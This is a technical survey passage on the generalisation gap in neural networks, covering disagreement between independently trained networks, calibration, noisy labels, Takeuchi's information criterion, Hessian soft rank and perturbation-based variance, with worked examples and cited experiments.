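The generalisation gap and the training-set variance are closely related in very simple problems. Suppose we predict a number drawn from a source with variance $\sigma^2$, under squared error, and our prediction is $c$ times the mean of $n$ training numbers from the same source. The gap is then $2c\sigma^2/n$ and the training-set variance is $c^2\sigma^2/n$. The gap is exactly twice the variance when $c=1$, but reducing $c$ to $\tfrac12$ halves the gap and cuts the variance to a quarter, so their ratio is not fixed even in this problem.

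This predictor gives the same output at every input, so replacing a training example changes the output equally at that example's input and at fresh inputs. A network's output can change differently at different inputs. For variance at fresh inputs to indicate the generalisation gap, training on an example must change the network's output in much the same way at that example's input as at fresh ones, and the change must be towards the example's label. Random scatter of equal size at training and fresh inputs raises the variance, but under squared error it adds the same amount to training and test loss, so the gap stays the same.

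Finally, the effects of single replacements must add up in a regular way. The Efron–Stein inequality, a general result about functions of independent draws, covers one direction:

$$\mathrm{Var}_S\big(h_S(x)\big)\le\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big(h_S(x)-h_{S^{(i)}}(x)\big)^2$$

where $h_S(x)$ is the prediction at input $x$ after training on $S$. If single replacements hardly move the prediction at $x$, the training-set variance there must be low. The two sides are equal when the effects of the examples simply add, as they do for the mean. Otherwise the variance can be low even though single replacements matter a lot.

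Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, constructed a classifier that has a large generalisation gap even though its predictions at fresh inputs hardly depend on the training sample. It stores the training set as a look-up table and returns the stored label for any input it has seen. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples that match it on the one informative feature. The task has 4,096 training examples with noisy labels, and even the best possible classifier gets 15% of fresh labels wrong. The look-up classifier has a training error of 0.1% and a test error of 15.1%, a gap of 15 points. Replacing a training example changes the prediction at that example's input, from the stored label to the vote, and almost nowhere else.

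A full-depth decision tree fitted the same training labels equally well, but its predictions varied widely between training sets and its test error was 28.1%. Training-set variance thus ranked the two classifiers correctly by test error, but did not reveal the first one's 15-point gap. The variance reflected the *excess error*, the error above that of the best possible classifier.

### Two networks that disagree

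Disagreement is much easier to measure than the loss at replaced examples, because it takes only two networks and some unlabelled inputs. It is also a variance. If a share $q_k$ of all trained networks votes for class $k$ at some input, two independently trained networks disagree there with probability

$$1-\sum_k q_k^2=\sum_k q_k(1-q_k)$$

Each term on the right is the variance of a vote, counted as 1 for class $k$ and 0 otherwise. Comparing two networks with separate training sets and seeds therefore measures the total variance of the votes, while comparing two with the same training set but different seeds measures only the part due to the seed.

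If both networks have a test error of $\varepsilon$, their disagreement can range from zero, when they make identical mistakes, to $2\varepsilon$, when their mistakes never overlap. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found that it is usually close to $\varepsilon$. They trained pairs of classifiers with the same procedure on disjoint random parts of a dataset, each containing the same number of examples. The pairs included ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, kernel methods on CIFAR images and pictures of clothing, and decision trees on 92 small classification tasks. Disagreement roughly matched test error in all these settings, even for classifiers with high test error, though some of the kernel results deviated slightly.

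To see why this is odd, take two networks that are each right half the time on a ten-class problem. They would agree on about 28% of inputs if their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, and on all inputs if they made the same mistakes. In practice, such pairs agree on about 50%.

Nakkiran and Bansal found that disagreement between networks equalled error on average over inputs, but not on each input separately. This contradicts the explanation that some inputs are so easy that every network classifies them correctly and the rest are so hard that every network predicts at random, because disagreement would then equal error on each input.

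Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) strengthened this result in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*. They found that two networks trained on the *same* data with different seeds also disagree at a rate close to their test error. They mainly used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and varied its width, learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation. They also tested other convolutional networks and fully connected ones. They trained nearly all of these networks until each fitted the training set, so test error nearly equalled the gap between test and training error.

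The table gives their averages over 100 ResNet-18 networks per row, each trained on 10,000 images.

| What differed between the networks | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 test error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
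| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

Disagreement between networks slightly exceeded test error when they were trained on separate images, but was lower than test error when they were trained on the same images, by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100.

The table also shows that most of the variance comes from the seed. On CIFAR-10, the total variance of the votes is about 0.348, and changing the initial weights alone gives 0.307. By the law of total variance, at most 0.041, or 12%, is due to the training sample once we average over seeds. On CIFAR-100 the figure is at most 14%. The disagreement experiments are therefore mostly evidence about seed variance, and they give much weaker support to claims about training-set variance in the strict sense, which Johnson and Zhang call instability.

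Across all the ResNet-18 variants on CIFAR-10, disagreement accounted for 94% to 99.8% of the variation in test error, depending on what differed within each pair. These figures make the method look better than it is, because they pool networks trained with and without data augmentation, and the two groups have very different test errors. Among networks without augmentation whose pairs differed only in data order, disagreement accounted for 73% of the variation, and it ranked variants correctly in about 79% of two-way comparisons. Disagreement is therefore useful but far from perfect for choosing between similar training recipes.

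A single pair of networks also gives a noisy estimate. In one set of runs, Jiang and colleagues found that the relative gap between disagreement and test error was about 11% with one pair per variant, and 3.4% when they averaged four pairs. Disagreement matched test error less closely for fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but the close match returned when they cut the training set to 2,000 images.

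### Why calibrated votes make disagreement equal error

Jiang and colleagues explained the equality by calibration. Suppose there are two classes, and consider all the inputs on which a share $q$ of the networks votes for class 1. Two networks drawn at random disagree on such an input if one votes for class 1 and the other for class 2, which has probability

$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q)$$

If the ensemble is calibrated, a share $q$ of these inputs really belongs to class 1, and on them a random network errs with probability $1-q$. The remaining share $1-q$ belongs to class 2, and there the network errs with probability $q$. The error rate is

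$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q)$$

The two rates are equal for every $q$, so they are equal over the whole dataset.

At $q=0.9$ the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 0.18. Out of 1,000 such inputs, 900 belong to class 1, and a random network gets 90 of them wrong on average. It also gets 90 of the 100 class 2 inputs wrong, which makes 180 errors in total. The equality fails on single inputs, because disagreement is 18% on every input while the error rate is 10% on those in class 1 and 90% on those in class 2. The error rate averages 18% only because 90% of the inputs belong to class 1.

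The same argument works for any number of classes. If $q_k(x)$ is the share of votes for class $k$ at input $x$, then

$$\Pr(\text{correct})=\sum_k\mathbb{E}\big[q_k(x)\,\mathbf{1}(y=k)\big]=\sum_k\mathbb{E}\big[q_k(x)^2\big]=\Pr(\text{agree})$$

where $\mathbf{1}(y=k)$ is 1 if the true class is $k$ and 0 otherwise. The middle step uses calibration: among inputs with the same share $q_k$, a fraction $q_k$ belongs to class $k$.

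Disagreement and error are no longer equal when the vote is overconfident. If 90% of the networks vote for class 1 on some inputs but only 80% of those inputs belong to it, disagreement is still 18% while the error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26%. Jiang and colleagues proved that the difference between the two rates cannot exceed a measure of calibration error that adds up the mismatches over all classes and vote shares. On CIFAR-10, this measure was about 0.04 for networks with separate training images and 0.10 for networks that differed only by seed, while the actual differences were 0.01 and 0.03. The bound is loose, but calibration error and the difference rose together, as expected if the explanation is correct.

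Calibration also affects how much measured test error should vary from seed to seed, which can be checked separately. On an input with vote share $q$, the variance of a network's error is $q(1-q)$, half the disagreement. If the ensemble is calibrated and errors on different inputs are roughly independent, the variance of the error measured on $n$ test inputs should be about the test error divided by $2n$. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained networks on all 511 ways of splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. The formula accounted for 99.6% of the variation in this variance between tasks.

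None of this explains why training produces calibrated ensembles. Jiang and colleagues said so, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that the earlier work on agreement gives no conditions under which independently trained models will agree.

### Can we rely on calibration without labels?

Disagreement is attractive because it can be measured without labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that applying the theory still requires them. To know that disagreement equals error on a new dataset, we have to know that the ensemble is calibrated there. Checking this takes labels, which we could use to measure the error directly.

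They also argued that the theorem has less content than it seems to. Expected disagreement is the error rate implied by reading an ensemble's vote shares as probabilities. If the ensemble is calibrated, those probabilities are right, so the implied error rate is too.

Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration can be taken for granted by training 25 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluating them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken photographs from another collection. On both test sets, every measure of calibration got worse as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10. The guarantee is therefore weakest where disagreement is high, which is where a warning would matter most.

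Kirsch and Gal's own results, however, undermine the calibration explanation more than the observed link between disagreement and test error. As calibration deteriorated, the difference between test error and disagreement levelled off, and test error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Calibration is sufficient but not necessary for disagreement to equal test error. Jiang and colleagues give an example with two classes, in which 10% of the networks vote for class 1 on half of the inputs and 20% do so on the other half, so disagreement is 25%. If the true frequencies of class 1 on the two halves are 25% and 0% respectively, the votes are badly calibrated but the error is still 25%.

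In the final version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues accepted the circularity as a caveat. They added that one can probably assume calibration when the test data come from the same source as the training data. The generalisation gap is measured on such data, so the objection has limited force there.

Disagreement between networks can be far lower than their error when the test data come from a different source than the training data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one type of picture and tested them on another, using PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Pretrained networks that learned from cartoons and were tested on paintings had an error of 25.6% and a disagreement of 25.3%. Those that learned from photographs and were tested on cartoons had an error of 67.2% but a disagreement of only 21.0%, because they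 had learned the same unsuitable rules and often agreed on the wrong answers.

Later tests had similarly mixed results. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels on 29 datasets that differ from the training data. One method uses agreement among many networks, often of different architectures, instead of between two seeds of one network. Its rank correlation with true accuracy exceeded 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets and reached 0.996 on a re-collected version of ImageNet. The correlation was −0.637 on tissue images from other hospitals, where the method tended to rank worse networks higher.

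Yu and colleagues found that agreement ranked networks better on a set of cell images (0.979) than on a set of artistic renditions of objects (0.926), although calibration was far worse on the cell images. This supports the view that disagreement can be informative without calibration, but only for ranking, because the estimated error rates can all be wrong even when the order is right.

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) avoids the calibration assumption by comparing the network with a simpler surrogate model that has a proven bound on test error. Whenever the network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. If the surrogate's error is at most 10% and the two disagree on 5% of inputs, the network's error is at most 15%, plus an allowance for the finite sample. The guarantee is useful only if we can find a surrogate that has a tight bound and mostly agrees with the network.

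### Noisy labels

Variability can also fail to reveal error even when training and test data come from the same source. Suppose that, for some type of input, 80% of the labels are class 1 and 20% are class 2, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases. The best possible classifier always answers class 1 and is wrong 20% of the time. If training on different samples always produced this classifier, its predictions would not vary at all, despite the 20% error.

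The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the most similar training example, so it answers class 1 for about 80% of training sets and class 2 for the rest. Its votes are calibrated, and its disagreement and error are both 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. Disagreement therefore equals error for the worse method but not for the better one. Nikolaou proves more generally that disagreement tracks excess error rather than error. For methods that fit noisy labels and still predict almost as well as possible, disagreement is lower than test error by the error of the best possible classifier.

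Fully trained deep networks behave somewhat like the nearest-neighbour rule. Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled a share $p$ of one CIFAR-10 class as another class and trained a wide residual network until it fitted every label. The network then gave the wrong label to about a share $p$ of the test images from the altered class. The best classifier would never do so while $p$ was below one half. This behaviour helps explain why disagreement matches error so well for single networks. On datasets with few ambiguous labels, error and excess error are also nearly the same, so they were hard to distinguish in the experiments.

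Disagreement should no longer match test error for methods that average out the noise, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. In Nikolaou's task, a random forest had a test error of 15.5%. Its variability, measured as the entropy of its prediction over repeated training samples, was 0.045 bits. With two classes, disagreement is at most half the entropy in bits, so two such forests would disagree on at most about 2.3% of inputs, far below their test error.

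This matters less when choosing between models on the same task, because the error of the best possible classifier is the same for all of them. Nikolaou tested this use on 15 real datasets with noisy labels, training each candidate on two disjoint halves of the data and picking the one whose predictions varied least. The accuracy gap between the chosen model and the best candidate was 60% smaller than when choosing by error on held-out data, whose labels are also noisy. It was about the same as with five-fold cross-validation, but the method used a quarter of the computation. The candidates were all flexible enough to fit their training data. The method fails when some candidates underfit, because their predictions can be stable but wrong, and when the noise affects one class more than another.

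## The view that curvature and sampling noise must be combined

A new training set changes the training loss and so moves its minimum. The distance it moves depends on both the curvature $H$ and the gradient covariance $C$. By the 1970s, statisticians had worked out this relation for models with one minimum and many more examples than weights. The relation gives formulas for the training-set variance and the generalisation gap.

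### How a new training set moves the minimum

Let $w^*$ be the weights with the lowest expected loss on fresh data, and $\hat w$ the weights with the lowest loss on a training set of $n$ examples. In the derivation, $H$ is the Hessian of the expected loss at $w^*$, and $C$ is the covariance of single-example gradients at $w^*$ over fresh data.

1. The expected gradient at $w^*$ is zero. The average gradient over the training set, $g=\nabla L(w^*)$, usually is not. It has mean zero and covariance $C/n$.
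2. The training gradient is zero at $\hat w$. Between $w^*$ and $\hat w$ it changes by about $H(\hat w-w^*)$, so $g+H(\hat w-w^*)\approx 0$ and $\hat w-w^*\approx -H^{-1}g$. A change of training set therefore moves the minimum by about $-H^{-1}$ times the change in the average gradient.
3. Across training sets, the covariance of the weights is therefore about $H^{-1}CH^{-1}/n$.
4. The test loss at $\hat w$ exceeds its lowest value by about $\tfrac12(\hat w-w^*)^\top H(\hat w-w^*)$, which averages $\tfrac{1}{2n}\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}C)$.
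5. The training loss has nearly the same curvature but its minimum is at $\hat w$, so it is lower at $\hat w$ than at $w^*$ by the same average amount. At $w^*$ itself, the expected training and test losses are equal, because $w^*$ does not depend on the training set.

Adding the rise in test loss to the fall in training loss gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{test}}(\hat w)-L(\hat w)\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}C)$$

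This is the correction term in Takeuchi's information criterion, published in 1976.

The inverse of $H$ is surprising at first, because it seems to favour sharp minima. With a single weight of curvature $a$ and gradient variance $c$, the gap is $c/(an)$. In a flat direction the weight moves further, and the variance of its position is $c/(a^2n)$. But each movement matters less, since the cost of a given squared distance is proportional to $a$. One factor of $a$ cancels. Whether a flat minimum is better then depends on how $c$ changes with $a$:

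| Gradient variance | Variance of the weight | Generalisation gap | Effect of more curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ is constant | $c/(a^2n)$ | $c/(an)$ | Smaller gap |
| $c=\alpha a$ | $\alpha/(an)$ | $\alpha/n$ | None |
| $c=\beta a^2$ | $\beta/n$ | $\beta a/n$ | Larger gap |

The shifted-copy argument for flat minima assumes $c=\beta a^2$. If instead $c=a$ and $n=1{,}000$, the standard deviation across training sets is 0.0022 for a weight with curvature 200 and 0.022 for a weight with curvature 2. Each weight adds 0.0005 to the expected test loss.

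The same shift in the weights gives the training-set variance. Let $J(x)$ be the gradient of the network's output at input $x$ with respect to the weights, written as a row. Moving the weights from $w^*$ to $\hat w$ changes the prediction by about $J(x)(\hat w-w^*)$. Averaged over inputs, its variance is

$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big(G\,H^{-1}CH^{-1}\big),\qquad G=\mathbb{E}\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]$$

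For the loss $\tfrac12(y-f)^2$, where $f$ is the prediction, the Hessian $H$ is $G$ minus the average of $(y-f)\nabla^2 f$. That average is zero if the output is linear in the weights, or if the errors average zero at every input. Then $G=H$, and the training-set variance equals the gap, $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}C)/n$. Without the $\tfrac12$ in the loss, the gap is twice the variance, as it was for the mean of $n$ numbers.

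For cross-entropy, instability replaces variance. A small change $\delta$ in the weights produces a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ between the old and new predictions, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, the gradient covariance we would get if the labels came from the network's own predicted probabilities. The difference between the weights from two independent training sets has covariance $2H^{-1}CH^{-1}/n$, so the expected divergence is $\mathrm{tr}(FH^{-1}CH^{-1})/n$. When $F=H$, this again equals the gap.

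### Where the derivation applies

*Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) lists the regularity conditions. There must be only one best setting of the weights, the curvature there must be positive in every direction, and $n$ must be large enough for the fitted weights to be roughly normally distributed around that setting. Training must also reach the minimum.

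Deep networks violate all of these conditions to some degree. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, gives different weights but the same function, so the best weights are not unique. The loss has almost no curvature in many directions, so $H^{-1}$ is enormous or does not exist. Networks often have more weights than training examples, and practitioners often stop training early.

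A single minimum also rules out seed variance, since every run on the same data would end in the same place. Takeuchi's formula therefore omits seed variance, which was by far the larger part of the variance in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

Papers also differ in whether they include the factor $1/n$. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) includes it, while the main formula of Naganuma and colleagues is $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}C)$ alone, which is $n$ times the predicted gap. The factor matters when comparing networks trained on different amounts of data, because doubling $n$ halves the predicted gap but leaves $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}C)$ the same.

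### A worked regression

Linear regression meets the conditions, so we can check the formulas there. Suppose the labels are $y=x^\top w^*+\varepsilon$, with $p$ weights and independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(y-x^\top w)^2$. The gradient for one example at $w^*$ is $-\varepsilon x$. Therefore

$$H=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top],\qquad C=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]=\sigma^2H,\qquad \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}C)}{n}=\frac{\sigma^2p}{n}$$

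With $p=10$, $n=1{,}000$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the gap between test and training loss is about 0.01. The noise alone would give a loss of 0.5. The weights partly fit the noise in the training labels, which lowers the training loss to about 0.495, and the resulting errors in the weights raise the test loss to about 0.505. The weights have covariance $\sigma^2H^{-1}/n$ across training sets, so the average variance of the predictions is $\sigma^2p/n$, also about 0.01.

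If we now multiply all the inputs by 10, the fitted weights become a tenth as large and the predictions stay the same. The Hessian and $C$ both become 100 times as large, so the gap and the training-set variance are still 0.01. If we instead raise the noise variance from 1 to 4, the Hessian stays the same while the gap and the training-set variance both rise to 0.04. In this problem, curvature alone gives no information about the gap or the training-set variance.

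Cross-entropy has a similar special case. If the model's probabilities are the true ones, then $C=H$ and the gap is $p/n$, the correction in Akaike's information criterion of 1974. The gap then depends on the number of weights $p$ and the number of training examples $n$, but not on curvature. For a network with 100 weights per training example, however, the correction would be 100, far more than the loss from random guessing.

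### Tests on neural networks

In 2019, Thomas and colleagues tested Takeuchi's formula on networks small enough for them to compute $H$ and $C$ exactly. They shrank the images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN to 7×7 grey pixels and trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to small convolutional networks. They also varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training images, from 5,000 to 50,000. Most eigenvalues of the Hessian were close to zero, so they discarded those below a thousandth of the largest and inverted the rest. A lower threshold sometimes made the estimates very noisy, and a higher one made them much too small.

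Takeuchi's formula tracked the generalisation gap closely across all these models, while the trace of the Hessian tracked it much less closely. A further experiment used networks with one hidden layer, trained on 2,000 SVHN images, and varied either the number of hidden units or the share of random labels. The formula again matched the gap better than the number of weights divided by $n$. It also did better than a measure of how strongly the loss responds to changes in the input.

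Thomas and colleagues found that $C$ and $H$ became nearly proportional early in training, as they are in the regression example. If $C=\alpha H$, and $k$ directions remain after discarding the small eigenvalues, the predicted gap is $\alpha k/n$. For a given $n$, the prediction then varies between networks with $k$ and with $\alpha$, which depends on the size of the errors. The total curvature has no separate effect, which fits the weak results for the trace.

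However, they computed $H$ and $C$ on labelled test data, and anyone who has such data can measure the gap directly. The results are therefore evidence about what the gap depends on, but they don't provide a way to predict it from the training set. On the training set, a network that fits every label perfectly has almost no gradient on any example, so $C$ is close to zero however large the gap is.

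Naganuma and colleagues extended the test to more than 5,000 trained networks, covering 12 architectures and four datasets. They argue that the formula should work near the *neural tangent kernel regime*, which describes very wide networks. In such a network, each weight needs to move only slightly for the outputs to fit the data. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights therefore hardly changes during training, and the network behaves almost linearly:

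$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

where $w_0$ is the initial setting. Training then amounts to linear regression, with the initial gradient $\nabla f(x;w_0)$ as a fixed list of features for each input. The kernel is the product $\nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';w_0)$, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. Outside this regime the network learns new features as it trains, and the comparison with linear regression fails.

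They used the number of weights per training example as a rough guide to whether a network is near the regime. Computing the full matrices for a small residual network, ResNet-8, would have taken nearly 200 terabytes of memory, so they mostly relied on approximations. The table gives rank correlations between the gap and the simplest approximation, $\mathrm{tr}(C)/\mathrm{tr}(F)$, across networks of the same design trained with different settings.

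| Network and data | Weights per example | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, shrunken MNIST | 0.09 | −0.46 |
| Three layers, shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | −0.63 |
| Six layers, MNIST | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-100 | 123 | 0.97 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.90 |

The ratio follows the gap well near the regime. In the MNIST and CIFAR experiments there, the traces of $H$, $F$ and $C$ showed no correlation with the gap when used alone, which strongly supports combining curvature with gradient noise. Outside the regime, the ratio has no dependable relation to the gap. Part of this failure comes from the approximation. Inverting the full matrix $F$ raises the correlation from −0.46 to 0.53 for the two-layer network, but the correlation remains at −0.62 for the three-layer network.

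The number of weights per example cannot be the whole explanation. A three-layer network with no non-linear units, but with connections that skip layers, had only 0.02 weights per example and reached a correlation of 0.93. The formula also worked well for some of Thomas and colleagues' networks that had fewer weights than training examples. Thomas and colleagues pooled different datasets and training-set sizes, which widens the range of gaps and makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Naganuma and colleagues compared networks of one design on one dataset, which is a harder test.

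The theoretical argument is weaker than the correlations. Takeuchi's derivation needs many examples per weight, whereas the networks nearest to the regime have many weights per example. Naganuma and colleagues argue that the curvature is positive in every direction because $F$ has the same eigenvalues as the kernel matrix over the training examples, but the two share only their non-zero eigenvalues. When there are more weights than rows in the kernel matrix, $F$ computed on the training set must also have zero eigenvalues, so it has no inverse. In practice they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to make it invertible, or avoid the inverse by taking the ratio of traces.

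The networks were also trained without batch normalisation or data augmentation, because both can move a network away from the regime. It is therefore unknown whether the correlation holds in networks trained with these standard techniques.

### Counting the directions that the data determine

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, use weight decay to deal with the missing inverse. Weight decay adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the training loss, which adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, so $H$ becomes $H+\lambda I$. If also $C=H$, Takeuchi's formula becomes approximately

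$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big)=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{h_i}{h_i+\lambda}$$

where $h_i$ are the eigenvalues of $H$. They call the sum the *soft rank* of the Hessian. An eigenvalue far above $\lambda$ counts as almost 1 and one far below it counts as almost 0, so the sum is roughly the number of directions in which the data, rather than the weight decay, determine the weights.

If the eigenvalues are 200, 2 and 0.002 and $\lambda=0.02$, their contributions to the soft rank are about 1, 0.99 and 0.09, which sum to 2.08. Doubling the largest eigenvalue nearly doubles the trace, from 202 to 402, but barely changes the soft rank. Unlike the trace, the soft rank therefore hardly distinguishes a steep direction from an extremely steep one. Shoham and colleagues still regard it as a measure of flatness because it never falls when an eigenvalue rises.

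The condition $C=H$ holds if the network is calibrated and both its errors and its uncertainty are unrelated to the derivatives of its outputs. Calibration here refers to the probabilities from one network, not the vote shares of an ensemble. For uncalibrated networks, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by $\mathrm{tr}(C)/\mathrm{tr}(F)$, which is roughly the squared error of the predicted probabilities divided by the error that the network's confidence implies.

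Suppose a network with two classes always gives one of them a probability of 99%. If it is right 99% of the time, its error matches its confidence and the ratio is 1. If it is right on every training example, the ratio on the training set is about 0.01. If it is right on only 90% of test examples, the ratio on the test set is about 9.9. An overfitted network therefore looks far better on the training set than it is, and computing $C$ more carefully from training data will not correct this. Shoham and colleagues conclude that the training set gives a reliable estimate of only the soft rank.

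They tested it on small networks like those of Thomas and colleagues, using only training data and substituting $F$ for $H$. Kendall's rank correlation with the gap was 0.84 for the soft rank, 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue. Ignoring ties, the soft rank therefore ordered about 92% of pairs of networks correctly, the trace 64% and the largest eigenvalue 54%. The soft rank's predictions worsened as overfitting increased.

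The comparison somewhat favours the soft rank because the weight decay varied by a factor of ten million across the networks. Stronger weight decay directly reduces the soft rank through $\lambda$ and also tends to reduce the generalisation gap. The trace does not contain $\lambda$, so some of the soft rank's advantage may come from its direct dependence on the strength of regularisation.

### Retraining after one replacement

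Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, propose a formula that avoids inverting the Hessian. They consider training twice with SGD, replacing one example but keeping the initial weights and the order of the examples the same. Let $\Delta_i$ be the resulting change in the final weights when example $i$ is the one replaced. They define *algorithmic variability* as $V=\tfrac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top]$, and their lemma states that, apart from small error terms,

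$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{test}}-L_{\text{train}}\big]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}(H_SV)$$

where $H_S$ is the Hessian of the training loss at the trained weights. The formula would apply to networks with many minima, and it states the combined view very directly, since the gap depends on how far the weights move and on how much curvature they meet.

It gives the wrong answer for the regression example. Replacing one example changes the average gradient by the difference between two independent gradients, divided by $n$. The shift in the weights therefore has covariance $V\approx2H^{-1}CH^{-1}/n^2$, and

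$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(HV)\approx\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}C)}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2p}{n^2}=0.00001$$

The true gap is 0.01, a thousand times as large.

The missing part is in the first-order term of the expansion. The proof starts from the replace-one identity, which expresses the gap as the rise in loss on a training example $z'$ when we replace it with another and retrain. To first order, this rise is the gradient on $z'$ times the shift in the weights. In regression, the shift contains $H^{-1}$ times that same gradient, divided by $n$. The product therefore averages $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}C)/n=0.01$, which is the whole gap to leading order.

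Lan and colleagues drop this term in their appendix, arguing that the gradient on $z'$ is nearly zero after training. But their stated assumption limits only the average gradient over the training set. At the minimum of a regression, that average is exactly zero, but single examples still have gradients of about $-\varepsilon x$. One can drop the term only if the model fits each example so closely that the example's gradient is much smaller than the curvature times the shift. Networks trained to almost zero loss may meet this condition, but noisy regression with few weights does not.

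A later step in the proof can be inaccurate even when the model fits the training data perfectly. It replaces the Hessian of the exchanged example with the average Hessian of the training set, although the exchange moves the weights mainly in the directions that affect that example. Suppose the inputs are orthogonal unit vectors, drawn from so many that no two examples share one, and the labels are 0.1 or −0.1 at random. Linear regression that starts from zero weights fits every training label exactly and predicts 0 for any new input. The training loss is 0 and the test loss is $\tfrac12(0.1)^2=0.005$, so the gap is 0.005. The exchanged example's own Hessian gives exactly this value, but the average Hessian gives $0.005/n$, because only one of its $n$ terms involves a direction in which the weights moved.

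The formula can still be useful for ranking models. In the ordinary regression example it equals Takeuchi's estimate divided by $n$, so the two rank models with equally large training sets in the same order. However, the formula gives the wrong size for the gap in both examples.

Lan and colleagues use the lemma to explain why SGD often generalises better than gradient descent on the full training set. The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary across samples by resampling a single sample. Mini-batches are such resamples, so Lan and colleagues interpret the differences between mini-batch gradients as an estimate of how much the solution depends on the training set. Smith and colleagues (2021) had already shown that SGD with small steps behaves as if the loss contained a penalty on these differences.

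They then added two explicit penalties, one proportional to the trace of the gradient covariance over the training set and the other to the squared distance between the current mini-batch gradient and the full gradient. They tested these on an artificial problem with two minima and on a sparse regression with 40 examples. In the regression, using both penalties reduced the best test loss by 14% compared with the covariance penalty alone. This is hard to explain with the lemma, because the two penalties are the same on average over random mini-batches, up to a constant factor. The mini-batch penalty is noisier, and the extra noise may itself have helped.

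The experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, used only the mini-batch penalty and left out the full gradient to save time. Small penalties consistently lowered the test loss of a convolutional network, but large ones sometimes raised it at high learning rates. Training took about 2.2 times as long with the penalty. Without the full gradient, this penalty resembles the one in sharpness-aware minimisation, so lower curvature could also explain the improvement.

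### Perturbing one trained network

Retraining is expensive, so it would be convenient to estimate variability by disturbing a single trained network. Arpit (2026), in *TPV*, studies the *test prediction variance*, the average squared change in the output when we add a small random vector to the trained weights. If the vector has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{tr}(G\Sigma)$$

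with $G=\mathbb{E}[J(x)^\top J(x)]$ as before. Computing $G$ takes inputs but no labels.

The variance depends on how the weights are disturbed. Rounding every weight to the nearest multiple of a small number $\delta$ gives $\Sigma=\tfrac{\delta^2}{12}I$. For a network with small errors under squared loss, where $G\approx H$, the variance is then $\tfrac{\delta^2}{12}\mathrm{tr}(H)$. SGD noise near a minimum also gives a multiple of the trace. Sharpness is therefore a good measure of how much rounding or leftover SGD noise disturbs a network's output, but a new training set moves the weights differently. To reproduce training-set variance, we would have to set $\Sigma=H^{-1}CH^{-1}/n$. Even then, the result matches training-set variance only if retraining ends near the same minimum and moves the weights so little that the output stays nearly linear in them.

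Arpit finds that the agreement is exact for linear regression with at least as many weights as examples, when we keep the training inputs and redraw only the label noise. The agreement covers all of the training-set variance only if redrawing the inputs adds no variance. This holds for ordinary regression with fewer weights than examples, because the average fitted weights are correct for every set of inputs. With more weights than examples, the fitted weights can only combine the training inputs, so their average normally changes with those inputs. Arpit's calculation excludes this effect by assuming that the true weights are also a combination of the training inputs.

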